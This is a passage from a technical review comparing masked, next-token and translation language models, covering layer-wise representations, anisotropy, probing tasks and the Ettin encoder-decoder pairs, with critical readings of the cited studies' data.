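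The proof leaves out the feed-forward sublayers and the residual connections. Omitting the residual connections is serious because they add each layer's output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the collapse that leads to the contradiction need not happen. Meng and colleagues reply that these components do not prevent the deficiency in practice, a claim that depends on the measurement rather than the proof.

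The measurement supports a weaker claim than exclusive reservation, because a direction outside the top 90% of the variance can still carry information about visible words that a linear probe could read. The comparison also includes no next-token model, so it does not show that masked training leaves visible words with fewer directions than next-token training would.

As a remedy, Meng and colleagues trained an encoder that reads only the visible words and never receives the mask symbol. A small extra network, discarded after training, takes the encoder's output along with the blanks and predicts the missing words. They report that visible words then used more of the space and that the encoder did better on GLUE and SQuAD, two standard tests of language understanding. The extra network also changes the architecture, so the better scores alone do not confirm the explanation.

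According to Cai and Shi, later theoretical work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) connects masked reconstruction to dimensional collapse, in which representations occupy only a few of the available directions, and derives guarantees for different masking strategies. That is a broader question than whether the mask symbol has dimensions of its own. The narrower question may matter more for masked diffusion than it did for RoBERTa, because on average half of the training input is mask symbols. If Meng and colleagues are right, a researcher who gives a diffusion model only clean text could find an unusually low effective rank and attribute it to the prediction task, when the mask symbol is the cause.

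## The first comparisons of masked, left-to-right and translation models

The guarantees above do not cover comparisons between masked and next-token models, so only measurement can show how much the two differ internally. The early comparisons date from 2019 and 2020. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained their own models on the same data. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, and Wu and colleagues compared models that others had released, which differed in much more than their training objective.

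### Three models trained on the same sentences

Voita and colleagues trained a next-token model, a masked model and a translation model on data from WMT, a shared task for machine translation. The main experiments used 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs, and others used up to 38 million English–French pairs. The translation model learned from both sides of each pair, while the two language models learned only from the English side. All three used a 6-layer Transformer with vectors of length 512, the same vocabulary of about 32,000 English word pieces and the same random starting weights. Runs with other starting weights, and with as few as 2.5 million pairs, gave the same patterns.

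The models still did not all use the same attention mask. The next-token model had access only to earlier words, while the other two had access to the whole sentence. The masked model trained for 1 million steps, and the others trained until they converged. The translation model also had a decoder, which takes the encoder's top-layer vectors and produces the German, but Voita and colleagues analysed only the encoder. So the attention mask and the length of training can explain a difference between these models, but the English text, the tokenizer and the encoder's size cannot.

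Their first measure was mutual information, the number of bits that a vector provides about the word at its position. This is hard to estimate for vectors of 512 numbers, so they grouped the vectors into clusters and measured how many bits a vector's cluster provides about the word. They used 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common word pieces and made 10,000 clusters at each layer. For example, suppose "is" and "was" were the only two words and were equally common. The cluster would provide 1 bit if no cluster contained both words, 0.53 bits if every cluster were 90% one word and 10% the other, and 0 bits if every cluster were an even mixture.

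As a check, for each of 100 words they gathered 1,000 occurrences and added 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar embeddings, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". They then measured what share of each occurrence's nearest neighbours were the same word. Chance would give 10%. The curves looked very similar to those for mutual information.

Both measures depend on distances between vectors, so a word's identity could still be decodable even if the vectors no longer cluster by it. When Voita and colleagues write that a model loses information about a word, it is safest to take this to mean that the vectors stop clustering by the word's identity.

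### One token's course up the layers

In the next-token model, the vector at "chef" gradually loses information about "chef" itself from the bottom layer to the top and gains information about the following word. Vectors for occurrences with the same preceding word also move apart, while those for occurrences with the same following word move closer together. Voita and colleagues also used CCG supertags, grammatical labels that record what a word combines with on its left and on its right. In the next-token model, the vectors first reflect the left part of the label more strongly, then less strongly as the right part emerges.

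In the masked model, by contrast, the vectors for unaltered text reflect the word's identity less and less at first, then more again in the top two layers. Neighbouring words become more important up to the second layer and less important after it. Voita and colleagues call the two stages context encoding and token reconstruction. In the translation encoder, the word's identity fades only a little, and its position in the sentence is still noticeable in the top layer.

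The word's identity may return because attention brings it in from other positions. As Voita explains in *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, a whole layer cannot regain information that the layer below has lost, but a single position can. The measures are also consistent with the identity staying in the vector all along as a minor component that the top layers enlarge.

### Why each loss would produce its profile

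The next-token model uses its top-layer vector at "chef" only to predict the following word. "Chef" and "cook" precede much the same words, so their top-layer vectors can be close together without increasing the loss. Later positions also read from the lower layers and may need the information that the word was "chef", but no position reads from the top layer. The translation encoder is under less pressure to discard information, because it predicts nothing from a single vector and the decoder needs the word's identity to translate it.

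For the masked model, the explanation lies in the way BERT's recipe, which Voita and colleagues followed, damages the text. Where this recipe displays a word at a target position, that word is equally likely to be the original or a random replacement, and the model must predict the original either way. Let $p$ be the probability of the displayed word given its context, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. An intact word turns up with weight $p/2$ and a random one with weight $1/(2V)$, so the displayed word is the original with a probability of about

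$$\frac{p}{p + 1/V}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, a displayed word that has a 1% chance in its context is the original with a probability of 0.997. For a word with a one-in-a-million chance, the probability is only 0.03. An ideal model therefore has to determine which words are likely in the context and then, for almost any displayed word that fits, output that word. This plausibly explains the two stages. It is also consistent with another test, in which Voita and colleagues looked only at randomly replaced words. Information about the displayed word fell from layer to layer, while information about the original rose.

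On this account, the model learns to reconstruct visible words because BERT's recipe also makes it predict words that were replaced at random or left unchanged, not because of masking. Voita and colleagues trained their masked model only with BERT's recipe, so their experiment cannot confirm this.

### Prediction target, attention mask or damaged input

Voita and colleagues also compared the three models layer by layer, using a weighted form of CCA on more than 100,000 tokens, far more than the vectors' 512 dimensions. Changing the objective changed the representations much more than changing the starting weights did. Most comparisons don't measure the effect of starting weights as a baseline. With that baseline, the result is good evidence that something about the training recipe shapes the representations.

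The comparison is weaker evidence that the prediction target shapes the representations. The masked and translation models were closer to each other than either was to the next-token model. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because both models read the whole sentence and both focus on the current word, either to rebuild it or to translate it. The experiment changes the attention mask and the target together, so it cannot separate their effects.

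Voita and colleagues did isolate the cause of one smaller difference. To measure a word's influence, they stopped the other positions from attending to it at one layer and recorded how much those positions' vectors changed. Rare words had an extreme influence at every layer of the next-token model and at the first layer of the translation model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. They then retrained the next-token and translation models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, without changing the prediction target, and the extreme influence disappeared.

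Based on the layer profiles, they suggested that masked models made better starting points for other tasks at the time because the top layer of a next-token model represents neither the current word nor its context well. This explanation applies only to the top layer, and one can use the representation from a middle layer instead.

### How context-specific the vectors are

Ethayarajh compared BERT and GPT-2, in versions with 12 layers each, with ELMo, an older model with two recurrent layers that reads text in both directions. For a word with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ in $n$ different contexts, he defined self-similarity as the average cosine between them:

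$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j \neq k}\cos(v_j, v_k).$$

A low value suggests that context has changed the vectors a great deal. He subtracted a baseline from this value. The baseline is the average cosine between randomly chosen words, and it would be about 0 if vectors pointed evenly in all directions. A high baseline means that the vectors lie in a narrow cone, which is called anisotropy.

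In GPT-2, the baseline was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose until the average cosine similarity between random words was almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also became more anisotropic in higher layers, although BERT peaked in its second-to-last layer. With the baseline subtracted, self-similarity decreased in higher layers in all three models. It was lowest in GPT-2, whose last layer Ethayarajh describes as almost maximally context-specific.

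The last-layer result follows from how adjusted self-similarity is calculated. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so where the baseline is 0.99, the adjusted value is at most 0.01, however the model treats context. Ranking GPT-2 and BERT by this measure therefore partly ranks them by anisotropy.

A related measure has another flaw, which is that it compares each word with a mean that includes the word itself. Ethayarajh took the average cosine between each word in a sentence and the mean of the sentence's vectors, and subtracted the same baseline. He found values above 0.20 in nearly every layer of BERT and ELMo and close to 0 in most layers of GPT-2, and concluded that words in one sentence resemble each other more than random words do in BERT and ELMo, but not in GPT-2. But a value of 0.20 need not indicate any resemblance, because $n$ unrelated vectors of equal length have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$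 with their mean, or 0.32 for ten words.

His best-known figure is that a single fixed vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's representations. This seems impossible under his formula, which measures the share of variance along the main direction. For vectors of equal length, that share is at least their average cosine, and in BERT's upper layers even random words have an average cosine of 0.4 or 0.5. He probably subtracted each word's mean vector first. In that case, the 5% describes variation around the mean and doesn't show how well the mean itself would serve as a fixed vector.

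### A few dimensions behind the narrow cone

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that the cone is mostly caused by a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributes. For example, if two vectors each have 767 coordinates chosen at random from +1 and −1, and both have 30 as their last coordinate, their cosine is about 900/1,667, or 0.54, even though the other 767 coordinates are unrelated.

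They ran Wikipedia text through four Transformers and added two older methods, Word2Vec and GloVe, which give every word one fixed vector. The table shows the most anisotropic layer of each Transformer. Its last column gives the share of the variation in cosines that the other coordinates explain after the largest contributing coordinate is removed.

| Model | Training | Average cosine of random words | Share from one coordinate | Variation still explained without it |
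|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | next-token | 0.885 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | masked | 0.506 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | masked | 0.745 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | tokens in shuffled order | 0.981 | almost 100% | 12% |
| Word2Vec | fixed vectors | 0.130 | 3% | nearly 100% |
| GloVe | fixed vectors | 0.104 | 11% | 99% |

In BERT's layer 11, removing one particular coordinate out of 768 almost completely changes which pairs of words count as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. Setting them to zero did not change the models' predictions in proportion to their contribution to cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's analyses with and without these dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to them. They recommend standardising every coordinate to mean 0 and equal variance before computing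 cosines.

The table is also evidence that anisotropy is not specific to next-token training. RoBERTa and BERT are both masked models, but the gap between them (0.24) is larger than that between RoBERTa and GPT-2 (0.14).

### What later work found about anisotropy

One explanation attributed anisotropy to training a model to predict words when most words are rare. Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, objected that it also appears in language models whose objectives should avoid this problem, and in Transformers for data other than text. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports an average cosine of 0.46 in the speech model wav2vec2, again with one dominant coordinate in nearly every layer.

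In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large Pythia models are close to isotropic, contrary to Godey and colleagues' suspicion that anisotropy is inherent to Transformers. Machina and Mercer attribute this to the final normalisation step, which rescales the vectors before the output. Pythia models are Transformers trained on next-token prediction, so neither that objective nor the architecture makes anisotropy inevitable.

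Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*. They compared a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model with a version of it that had been given bidirectional attention and further training on masked words. They expected anisotropy to fall, since BERT had scored below GPT-2, but it rose at every layer. (Their conclusion once says "isotropy" where the results require "anisotropy".) The two versions had the same tokenizer and size, but they differed in attention mask, loss and amount of training, so any of these could have caused the rise. The result makes it hard to attribute BERT's lower score to bidirectional attention or masked training in general. The most anisotropic version, produced by supervised contrastive training, generally did best on their probing tasks, so anisotropy was also a poor guide to quality.

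In the most recent evidence, word frequency plays a role. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, measured how far each token's input embedding moved from its own average position during training. In the next-token families Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In two sizes of EuroBERT, a masked model, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. The training objective could explain the difference. Another possible explanation, offered by Bernas and colleagues, is that EuroBERT's developers balanced its training data across languages, which keeps the most common English words from dominating.

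They also measured how strongly the training gradients concentrate in the main directions of a model's early activations, as a ratio to an equally large set of other directions. They link this concentration to anisotropy and report that it is generally weaker in encoders, especially EuroBERT. But encoders vary widely. Early in training, at the input to the first layer, the ratio was about 11 for the larger EuroBERT and 225 for ModernCamemBERT, another encoder. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic of six recent language models. Because individual models differ this much, comparing one BERT with one GPT-2 cannot show how their objectives affect the spread of vectors.

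### Whole representations and single neurons

Wu and colleagues compared several versions of ELMo, GPT, BERT and XLNet on the same news text. For each neuron (a single coordinate of a layer's vector), they found the strongest correlation with any neuron in another layer, then averaged these correlations. The average was high between layers of the same model and low between layers of different models. CKA, which compares whole representations, showed considerable similarity between different models. Similarity was highest when they predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of all the neurons in the other model's layer. The models therefore seem to hold much of the same information but distribute it differently across their neurons.

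The mismatch between neurons is not evidence that the objective has an effect, because the pairs of Pythia models in the previous section share an objective and also line up better after a rotation than after a reordering of axes. A few coordinates may also determine much of a CKA score, since linear CKA gives the most weight to directions of high variance and rogue dimensions have unusually high variance.

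The best evidence in this comparison that the objective affects representations comes from a version of ELMo built from Transformer layers. ELMo is trained on next-token prediction both left-to-right and right-to-left. The Transformer version resembled the recurrent ELMo models, and it resembled GPT more than it did BERT or XLNet. Shared training data could explain its likeness to the other ELMo models but not to GPT, which was trained on different text. However, Transformer ELMo and GPT both use one-sided context and predict the next word, so this comparison, like the experiment by Voita and colleagues, can't separate the effect of the attention mask from that of the prediction target.

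In both designs, different models are most alike in their lower layers and diverge towards the top. Unequal training data could explain the divergence among the released models, but Voita and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on the same English sentences. Shared starting weights could explain why the lower layers of their models are alike, but the released models did not share starting weights. A simpler explanation for both cases is that the lower layers are close to the input, which is the same for every model, while the upper layers are close to the prediction, which differs between models.

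## Objectives that ask for no linguistic knowledge, and what probes can tell apart

The comparisons from 2019 and 2020 could not separate the effect of the prediction target from that of the attention mask. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT-style models on different tasks, all with bidirectional attention and the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and English Wikipedia. They expected models to learn less about language from tasks with no apparent connection to it, but their probes found mostly small differences.

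### Five training tasks

Two of the tasks clearly require some knowledge of English. One is masked prediction as in BERT, without the next-sentence task. The other is manipulated word detection, which replaces 10% of the tokens with tokens from the same text and another 10% with random tokens from the vocabulary. The model has to find the replacements.

The other three tasks hide tokens, as masked prediction does, but the model predicts something other than the token itself. In the first-character task, it predicts only the token's first character, so "cat" and "computer" have the same answer. In the character-code task, it predicts the remainder when the sum of the characters' ASCII codes (the numbers computers use to store letters) is divided by 5. The codes in "burned" add up to 640, so the answer is 0. In the random task, each hidden token gets a random label from 0 to 4.

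Alajrami and Aletras used three model sizes: BASE with 12 layers, MEDIUM with eight and SMALL with four. BASE trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 32 and the other two for 250,000 steps on batches of 64, so every model processed 16 million sequences. They then fine-tuned each model on the GLUE tests of language understanding, with these average scores:

| Training task | BASE | MEDIUM | SMALL |
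|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | 79.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| Detection | 79.8 | 75.7 | 72.5 |
| First character | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Character code | 75.2 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| Random label | 56.4 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The standard deviations over five fine-tuning runs were between 0.1 and 0.6.

### Predicting a character code still means guessing the word

Alajrami and Aletras class the first-character and character-code tasks as non-linguistic because a person could hardly guess how the label relates to the text. But a task can be opaque to people and still reward knowledge of language. The character code depends only on the hidden word. The best prediction therefore adds up the probabilities of all the words that share a code. Writing $c(w)$ for the code of word $w$ and $\tilde{x}$ for the damaged text,

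$$P(k \mid \tilde{x}) = \sum_{w:\,c(w)=k} p(w \mid \tilde{x}).$$

Suppose the missing word in "The chef □ the soup" is "burned" with probability 0.5, "salted" with 0.3 and "tasted" with 0.2. Their codes are 0, 2 and 0, so the right answer is 0 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3. The network has to learn a fixed list of each word's code, but the difficult part is still working out which words fit, as in masked prediction.

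The tasks differ in how much a model can learn from each answer. A label with five values carries at most 2.3 bits and one with 29 values, as in the first-character task, at most 4.9, while a word from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry up to 14.9. Both tasks are coarse versions of masked prediction, so the similarity of the models they produce is not very surprising and is weak evidence that the objective doesn't matter. Only the random task requires no linguistic knowledge, because its best general strategy is to give each of the five labels a probability of one fifth, whatever the text.

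### A probe that separates the tasks and one that hardly does

Alajrami and Aletras ran nine standard probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. Their classifier was a small neural network, which can detect more than a linear probe. Its input was the vector at the marker BERT places at the start of every text. Without the next-sentence task, none of the five losses appears to have a target at that position, so the vector contains whatever information attention collects there.

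The tasks differ clearly on a probe for whether two neighbouring words have swapped places. These are accuracies for BASE, with standard deviations over three runs, and guessing would score 50%:

| Layer | Masked | Detection | First character | Character code | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56.6 ± 0.3 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 0.0 |
| 6 | 60.0 ± 0.7 | 83.3 ± 0.4 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 69.6 ± 1.4 | 50.0 ± 0.0 |
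| 9 | 81.4 ± 0.7 | 89.5 ± 0.2 | 82.4 ± 0.7 | 81.7 ± 0.8 | 67.0 ± 0.3 |
| 11 | 86.5 ± 0.1 | 91.2 ± 0.6 | 85.0 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 68.9 ± 0.4 |
| 12 | 82.3 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 0.7 | 83.3 ± 0.2 | 82.4 ± 0.2 | 68.4 ± 0.1 |

The detection model's lead is unsurprising, because much of its training consisted of finding misplaced words. The lead also depends heavily on the choice of layer. Detection beats the first-character task by 33 points at layer 6, but by only 6 when each model's best layer is used. The repeated 50.0 ± 0.0 probably means that the classifier gave every sentence the same answer. If so, the probe failed to train, and the score is weak evidence about what the vectors contain.

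Scores for detecting tense differ little between the tasks. At the best layer of SMALL, a probe for whether the main verb is in the present or the past scored between 85.5% (± 0.5, random) and 86.5% (± 0.2, detection). The random model already reached 84.4% at its first layer.

The standard deviations probably come from retraining the probe, since training each language model three times would have taken a lot of compute. They therefore don't measure how much scores vary with the models' random starting weights, and that variation may explain a gap of one or two points between tasks.

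### What the random task reveals about the probes

The results have two possible explanations. The architecture and the training text may supply most of what probes find, leaving little for the objective to add. Alajrami and Aletras lean toward this explanation, and speculate that training data and model size matter more than the objective. But they trained every model on the same text, so they could not test the effect of data. Alternatively, the objective may add a lot that these probes cannot detect.

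The random model is the best control for deciding between them, but not at BASE. There, Alajrami and Aletras trained it with a twentieth of the learning rate that they used for masked prediction. It scored 13 points lower on GLUE than the smaller MEDIUM model with the same task, which suggests that the learning rate held it back. At MEDIUM the two tasks had the same learning rate. The best-layer accuracies there were:

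| Probe for | Masked | Detection | First character | Character code | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 92.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 90.4 | 92.9 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 41.1 | 42.6 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 42.4 |
| Top-level phrases | 76.9 | 83.0 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 71.5 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 80.8 | 84.6 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 74.2 |
| Tense of the main verb | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
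| Number of the subject | 86.7 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| Number of the object | 83.7 | 81.9 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 85.7 |
| A noun or verb replaced | 56.1 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| Two clauses swapped | 63.5 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 64.7 | 61.5 |

A model trained on random labels equals or beats one trained with masked prediction on four of the nine probes. Random labels can't have taught the model English tense. More plausibly, the probe learns tense from its own 100,000 labelled sentences and needs only a vector that preserves which words were present, since a word like "burned" indicates the past tense. The scores on these four probes therefore don't measure what masked prediction taught the model.

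The architecture alone does not explain the scores either. Alajrami and Aletras quote Jawahar and colleagues' results for an untrained BERT, where the probe scored 92.5% on sentence length but only 63.8% on tense and 50.1% on swapped words. Training on random labels made the words and their order easier to recover. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the model learned which words occur together, but the labels contain no such information. The model may instead have memorised the labels. If a token kept its random label over several passes through the text, the model could lower its loss by telling contexts apart.

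The probe for a replaced noun or verb shows the effect of the objective most clearly. Knowing which words are present doesn't help much, because the probe has to detect that a word doesn't fit. At all three sizes, the ranking from best to worst is masked prediction, detection, first character, character code and random, though the two character tasks are practically tied at SMALL. Among the four tasks that hide tokens, this ranking matches how much each label reveals about the word. At BASE, scores range from 61.7% for masked prediction to 50.4%, which is chance, for random.

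The fine-tuning results also suggest that the probes miss something. At BASE, the character-code model beat the masked model on six of the nine probes, including top-level phrases, where it scored 81.4% against 76.9%. (The paper's text gives 83.6% for masked prediction on that probe, but its table lists this as the detection model's score.) Yet the masked model did better on CoLA, the part of GLUE that tests whether a model can recognize acceptable English sentences, scoring 52.8 against 42.0. Fine-tuning changes the model, so CoLA doesn't directly measure what it knew beforehand, but the probe scores alone would have led a researcher to expect the opposite result.

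### Syntax probes and grammar tests

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with better probe scores also do better on grammar. They used 32 released models of up to 8 billion parameters: 21 next-token decoders, seven encoders and four versions of T5.

Their main probe is trained to recover a sentence's parse tree from the model's word vectors. In the tree for "The chef burned the soup", "chef" and "soup" are each one link from "burned", so they are two links apart. The probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes $\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert_2^2$, the squared distance between two words' transformed vectors, as close as possible to the number of links between the words. Its score is the share of true links it recovers. The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as the grammatical "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina"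 and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Across the 32 models, neither the probe score (p = 0.117) nor the scores of two other syntax probes (p = 0.157 and 0.998) significantly predicted the BLiMP score. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between a pronoun like "themselves" and its antecedent showed a significant relation, and only for two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained on word meaning significantly predicted scores on irregular verb forms. They also checked whether the probe found the crucial link in individual sentences from four difficult sets, for instance between "prints" and "aggravate". On three of the sets, for most models, either the probe or the model succeeded while the other failed in 40 to 60% of the pairs, about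 as often as two independent coin flips would disagree.

Agarwal and colleagues' null result comes from only 32 models, so it is less decisive than their conclusion that probing does "not at all" predict performance. Their slope of 0.133 and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30. Ten more points on the probe could therefore correspond to up to three more points on BLiMP, enough to matter in a close comparison. The models also differed in size, data and objective, any of which could hide a relationship between probe and BLiMP scores.

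BLiMP is not a perfect standard either, because a sentence's probability reflects more than its grammar. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe on ordinary sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. Across six next-token models, the probe judged grammaticality in BLiMP and two other English benchmarks more accurately than the models' own probabilities did. It was worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, and its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the probabilities (0.09 to 0.47). The study did not compare training objectives, but it means that a mismatch between a probe and BLiMP can be due to the limits of either measure, since a model may represent an error that has little effect on its probabilities.

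### A regression of accuracy on model type

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles published up to July 2025 on syntax in Transformers. Only 13% of them compared bidirectional with causal models, and BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results.

Graichen and colleagues compared the two types across studies by fitting a regression to 134 average BLiMP scores, adjusting for the amount of training data, the model and the study. Causal models scored 8.9 points lower (standard error 2.16). In a second regression, on 1,577 accuracies from other tests in many languages, causal models scored 1.8 points higher, but the standard error was about 3, so the true difference could easily be zero.

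The BLiMP gap cannot be attributed to the training objective alone, because the model types also differ in their attention masks. The scoring may differ between them too. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, added up a causal model's next-token log-probabilities, but scored encoders by hiding each word in turn and predicting it from both sides. Graichen and colleagues also left model size out of the regression and assumed that each extra billion training tokens adds the same amount, although they describe the benefit as growing with the logarithm of the number of tokens. They found only causal models above 1 billion parameters or 30 billion training tokens, so the gap may not hold for current models.

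Of 147 probing studies in the review, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with no substantial differences between phenomena, whereas accuracy on behavioural tests varied clearly by phenomenon. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' warning about probes. Publication bias may explain part of the uniformity among probing studies, and whether a study found syntax is too coarse a measure of how well a model represents it.

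### What two probe scores can establish

A probe can show that the objective changes how easily a classifier recovers a property from a particular layer and position, provided that everything else matches. The sentence-length results in Alajrami and Aletras's data come close to meeting that condition. At BASE, the probe's accuracy for masked prediction fell from 96.0% at layer 2 to 73.9% at layer 12, while for the random task it was still 93.6% at the top layer. Top-layer accuracy was also lower for the masked model at MEDIUM (70.5% against 83.2%) and SMALL (77.2% against 84.7%), where the learning rates were equal. The prediction target is the best remaining explanation, because the attention mask, text and architecture were the same at each size, and a gap that appears at all three sizes is unlikely to come from the random seed.

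The lower layers of the model trained with masked prediction contain information about length, and other positions may too, so even this result doesn't mean the model lacks it. Equal scores are even weaker evidence, because the probe may have learned the property from its own training sentences, as the random task suggests for tense. None of these comparisons altered the representations to test whether a model uses the property.

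## Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

Alajrami and Aletras kept the text and the attention mask fixed, but none of their five tasks was next-token prediction. Comparing next-token prediction with masked training requires pairs of models trained on the same text. Voita and colleagues (2019) trained such a pair, with six layers each, on a few million sentences. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained much larger pairs on up to 2 trillion tokens. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models on up to 100 billion tokens, using the two objectives separately and in sequence.

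Both studies measure how well the models perform on tasks, which is only indirect evidence about their representations. Most of the scores come after fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the task and changes its weights. Scores also depend on how the researchers get an answer from the model, so a low-scoring model may represent information that the test didn't reveal.

### The Ettin pairs

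Ettin, a suite of models by Weller and colleagues, has an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both are complete models, but the encoders use bidirectional attention and masked training, while the decoders use causal attention and next-token training. The two models in a pair have the same layers, vector length, tokenizer, learning rate and training text. They differ in both objective and attention mask, so comparing them still can't separate the effects of those two. The encoders had 30% of their tokens masked for most of training and 15% at the end, so the decoders learned from more than three times as many predictions.

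A shared training recipe could still suit one type of model better, especially since this one came from ModernBERT, an encoder. Weller and colleagues therefore compared both types with other models of similar size. Their 150M encoder averaged 88.9 on GLUE against ModernBERT's 88.4, and their 1B decoder averaged 59.0 on ten language tasks against 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The recipe doesn't seem to have put either type at a disadvantage.

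They compared the pairs on three measures:

- MNLI gives the model two sentences, such as "The chef burned the soup" and "The soup was perfect", and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The score is accuracy after fine-tuning.
- MS MARCO tests retrieval, with real search queries and passages from the web. The score, nDCG@10, is higher the nearer the relevant passages are to the top of the first ten results. If only one passage is relevant and it comes at rank $r$, the score is $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0 below tenth. The table multiplies it by 100.
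- The generative score is an average over ten tasks without fine-tuning. Despite the name, eight of them offer a choice of answers.

| Size | MNLI: encoder | MNLI: decoder | Retrieval: encoder | Retrieval: decoder | Generative: encoder | Generative: decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
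| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

The encoder leads on MNLI and retrieval at every size, even though it had fewer training targets than the decoder. The decoder leads on the generative tasks.

The type of model can matter more than its size. The 400M encoder beats the 1B decoder on MNLI (91.3 to 89.9), and the 400M decoder beats the 1B encoder on the generative tasks (53.1 to 50.7). These comparisons across sizes are less dramatic than they look, because Weller and colleagues lacked the computing time to train the 1B models on more than 667 billion tokens, a third of what the others had. The 400M models therefore used slightly more training compute, by a standard rough measure that multiplies parameters by tokens.

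The generative column is the hardest to interpret, because encoders aren't built to continue a text. Weller and colleagues put three mask symbols at the end of the text, had the encoder fill in the first, and repeated the process. They acknowledge that this method could be improved. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the 1B encoder scored 7.6 and the 1B decoder scored 29.3. The encoder may have learned fewer facts, or it may represent facts that this method fails to elicit.

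Weller and colleagues write that encoders beat decoders on SciQ, a set of science questions, but this is probably due to a labelling error. The decoders' scores for SciQ and another task, Social IQA, are swapped between two of their tables. The scores for other developers' models suggest that the earlier table is right, and if so, the 400M decoder wins on SciQ by 91.8 to 65.6.

### Switching a finished model to the other objective

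Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model on the other objective for 50 billion tokens, or a third of that for the 1B models. The encoders switched to ordinary next-token prediction. The decoders switched to a variant of masked prediction that predicts each hidden word from the vector one position before it. In "The chef □ the soup", the model predicts "burned" from the vector at "chef", as in next-token training, but that vector can now also contain information from "the soup".

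Each cell in the table below gives the scores before and after the switch and, in brackets, the score of the model that the switched model was meant to match.

| Size | MNLI: decoder switched to masked | Retrieval: decoder switched to masked | Generative: encoder switched to next-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68M | 83.9 → 83.9 (87.0) | 36.1 → 37.9 (38.2) | 39.1 → 42.1 (41.8) |
| 150M | 85.6 → 85.8 (89.2) | 37.7 → 39.5 (40.0) | 42.9 → 43.6 (46.2) |
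| 400M | 88.2 → 87.6 (91.3) | 39.9 → 41.4 (42.2) | 48.2 → 49.1 (53.1) |
| 1B | 89.9 → 89.0 (91.8) | 41.7 → 43.2 (43.4) | 50.7 → 52.2 (59.0) |

On retrieval, the switch closed most of the gap, leaving between 7% and 35% of it at sizes from 32M up. At 17M, the switched decoder scored slightly higher than the encoder. On MNLI, almost none of the gap closed, and it grew at the two largest sizes. On the generative tasks, about four fifths of the gap remained at 150M and above, although the method of answering also changed with the switch. On two harder tests at 1B, the switched encoder scored 18.9 to the decoder's 32.0 on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, but 37.0 to the decoder's 27.0 on a version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

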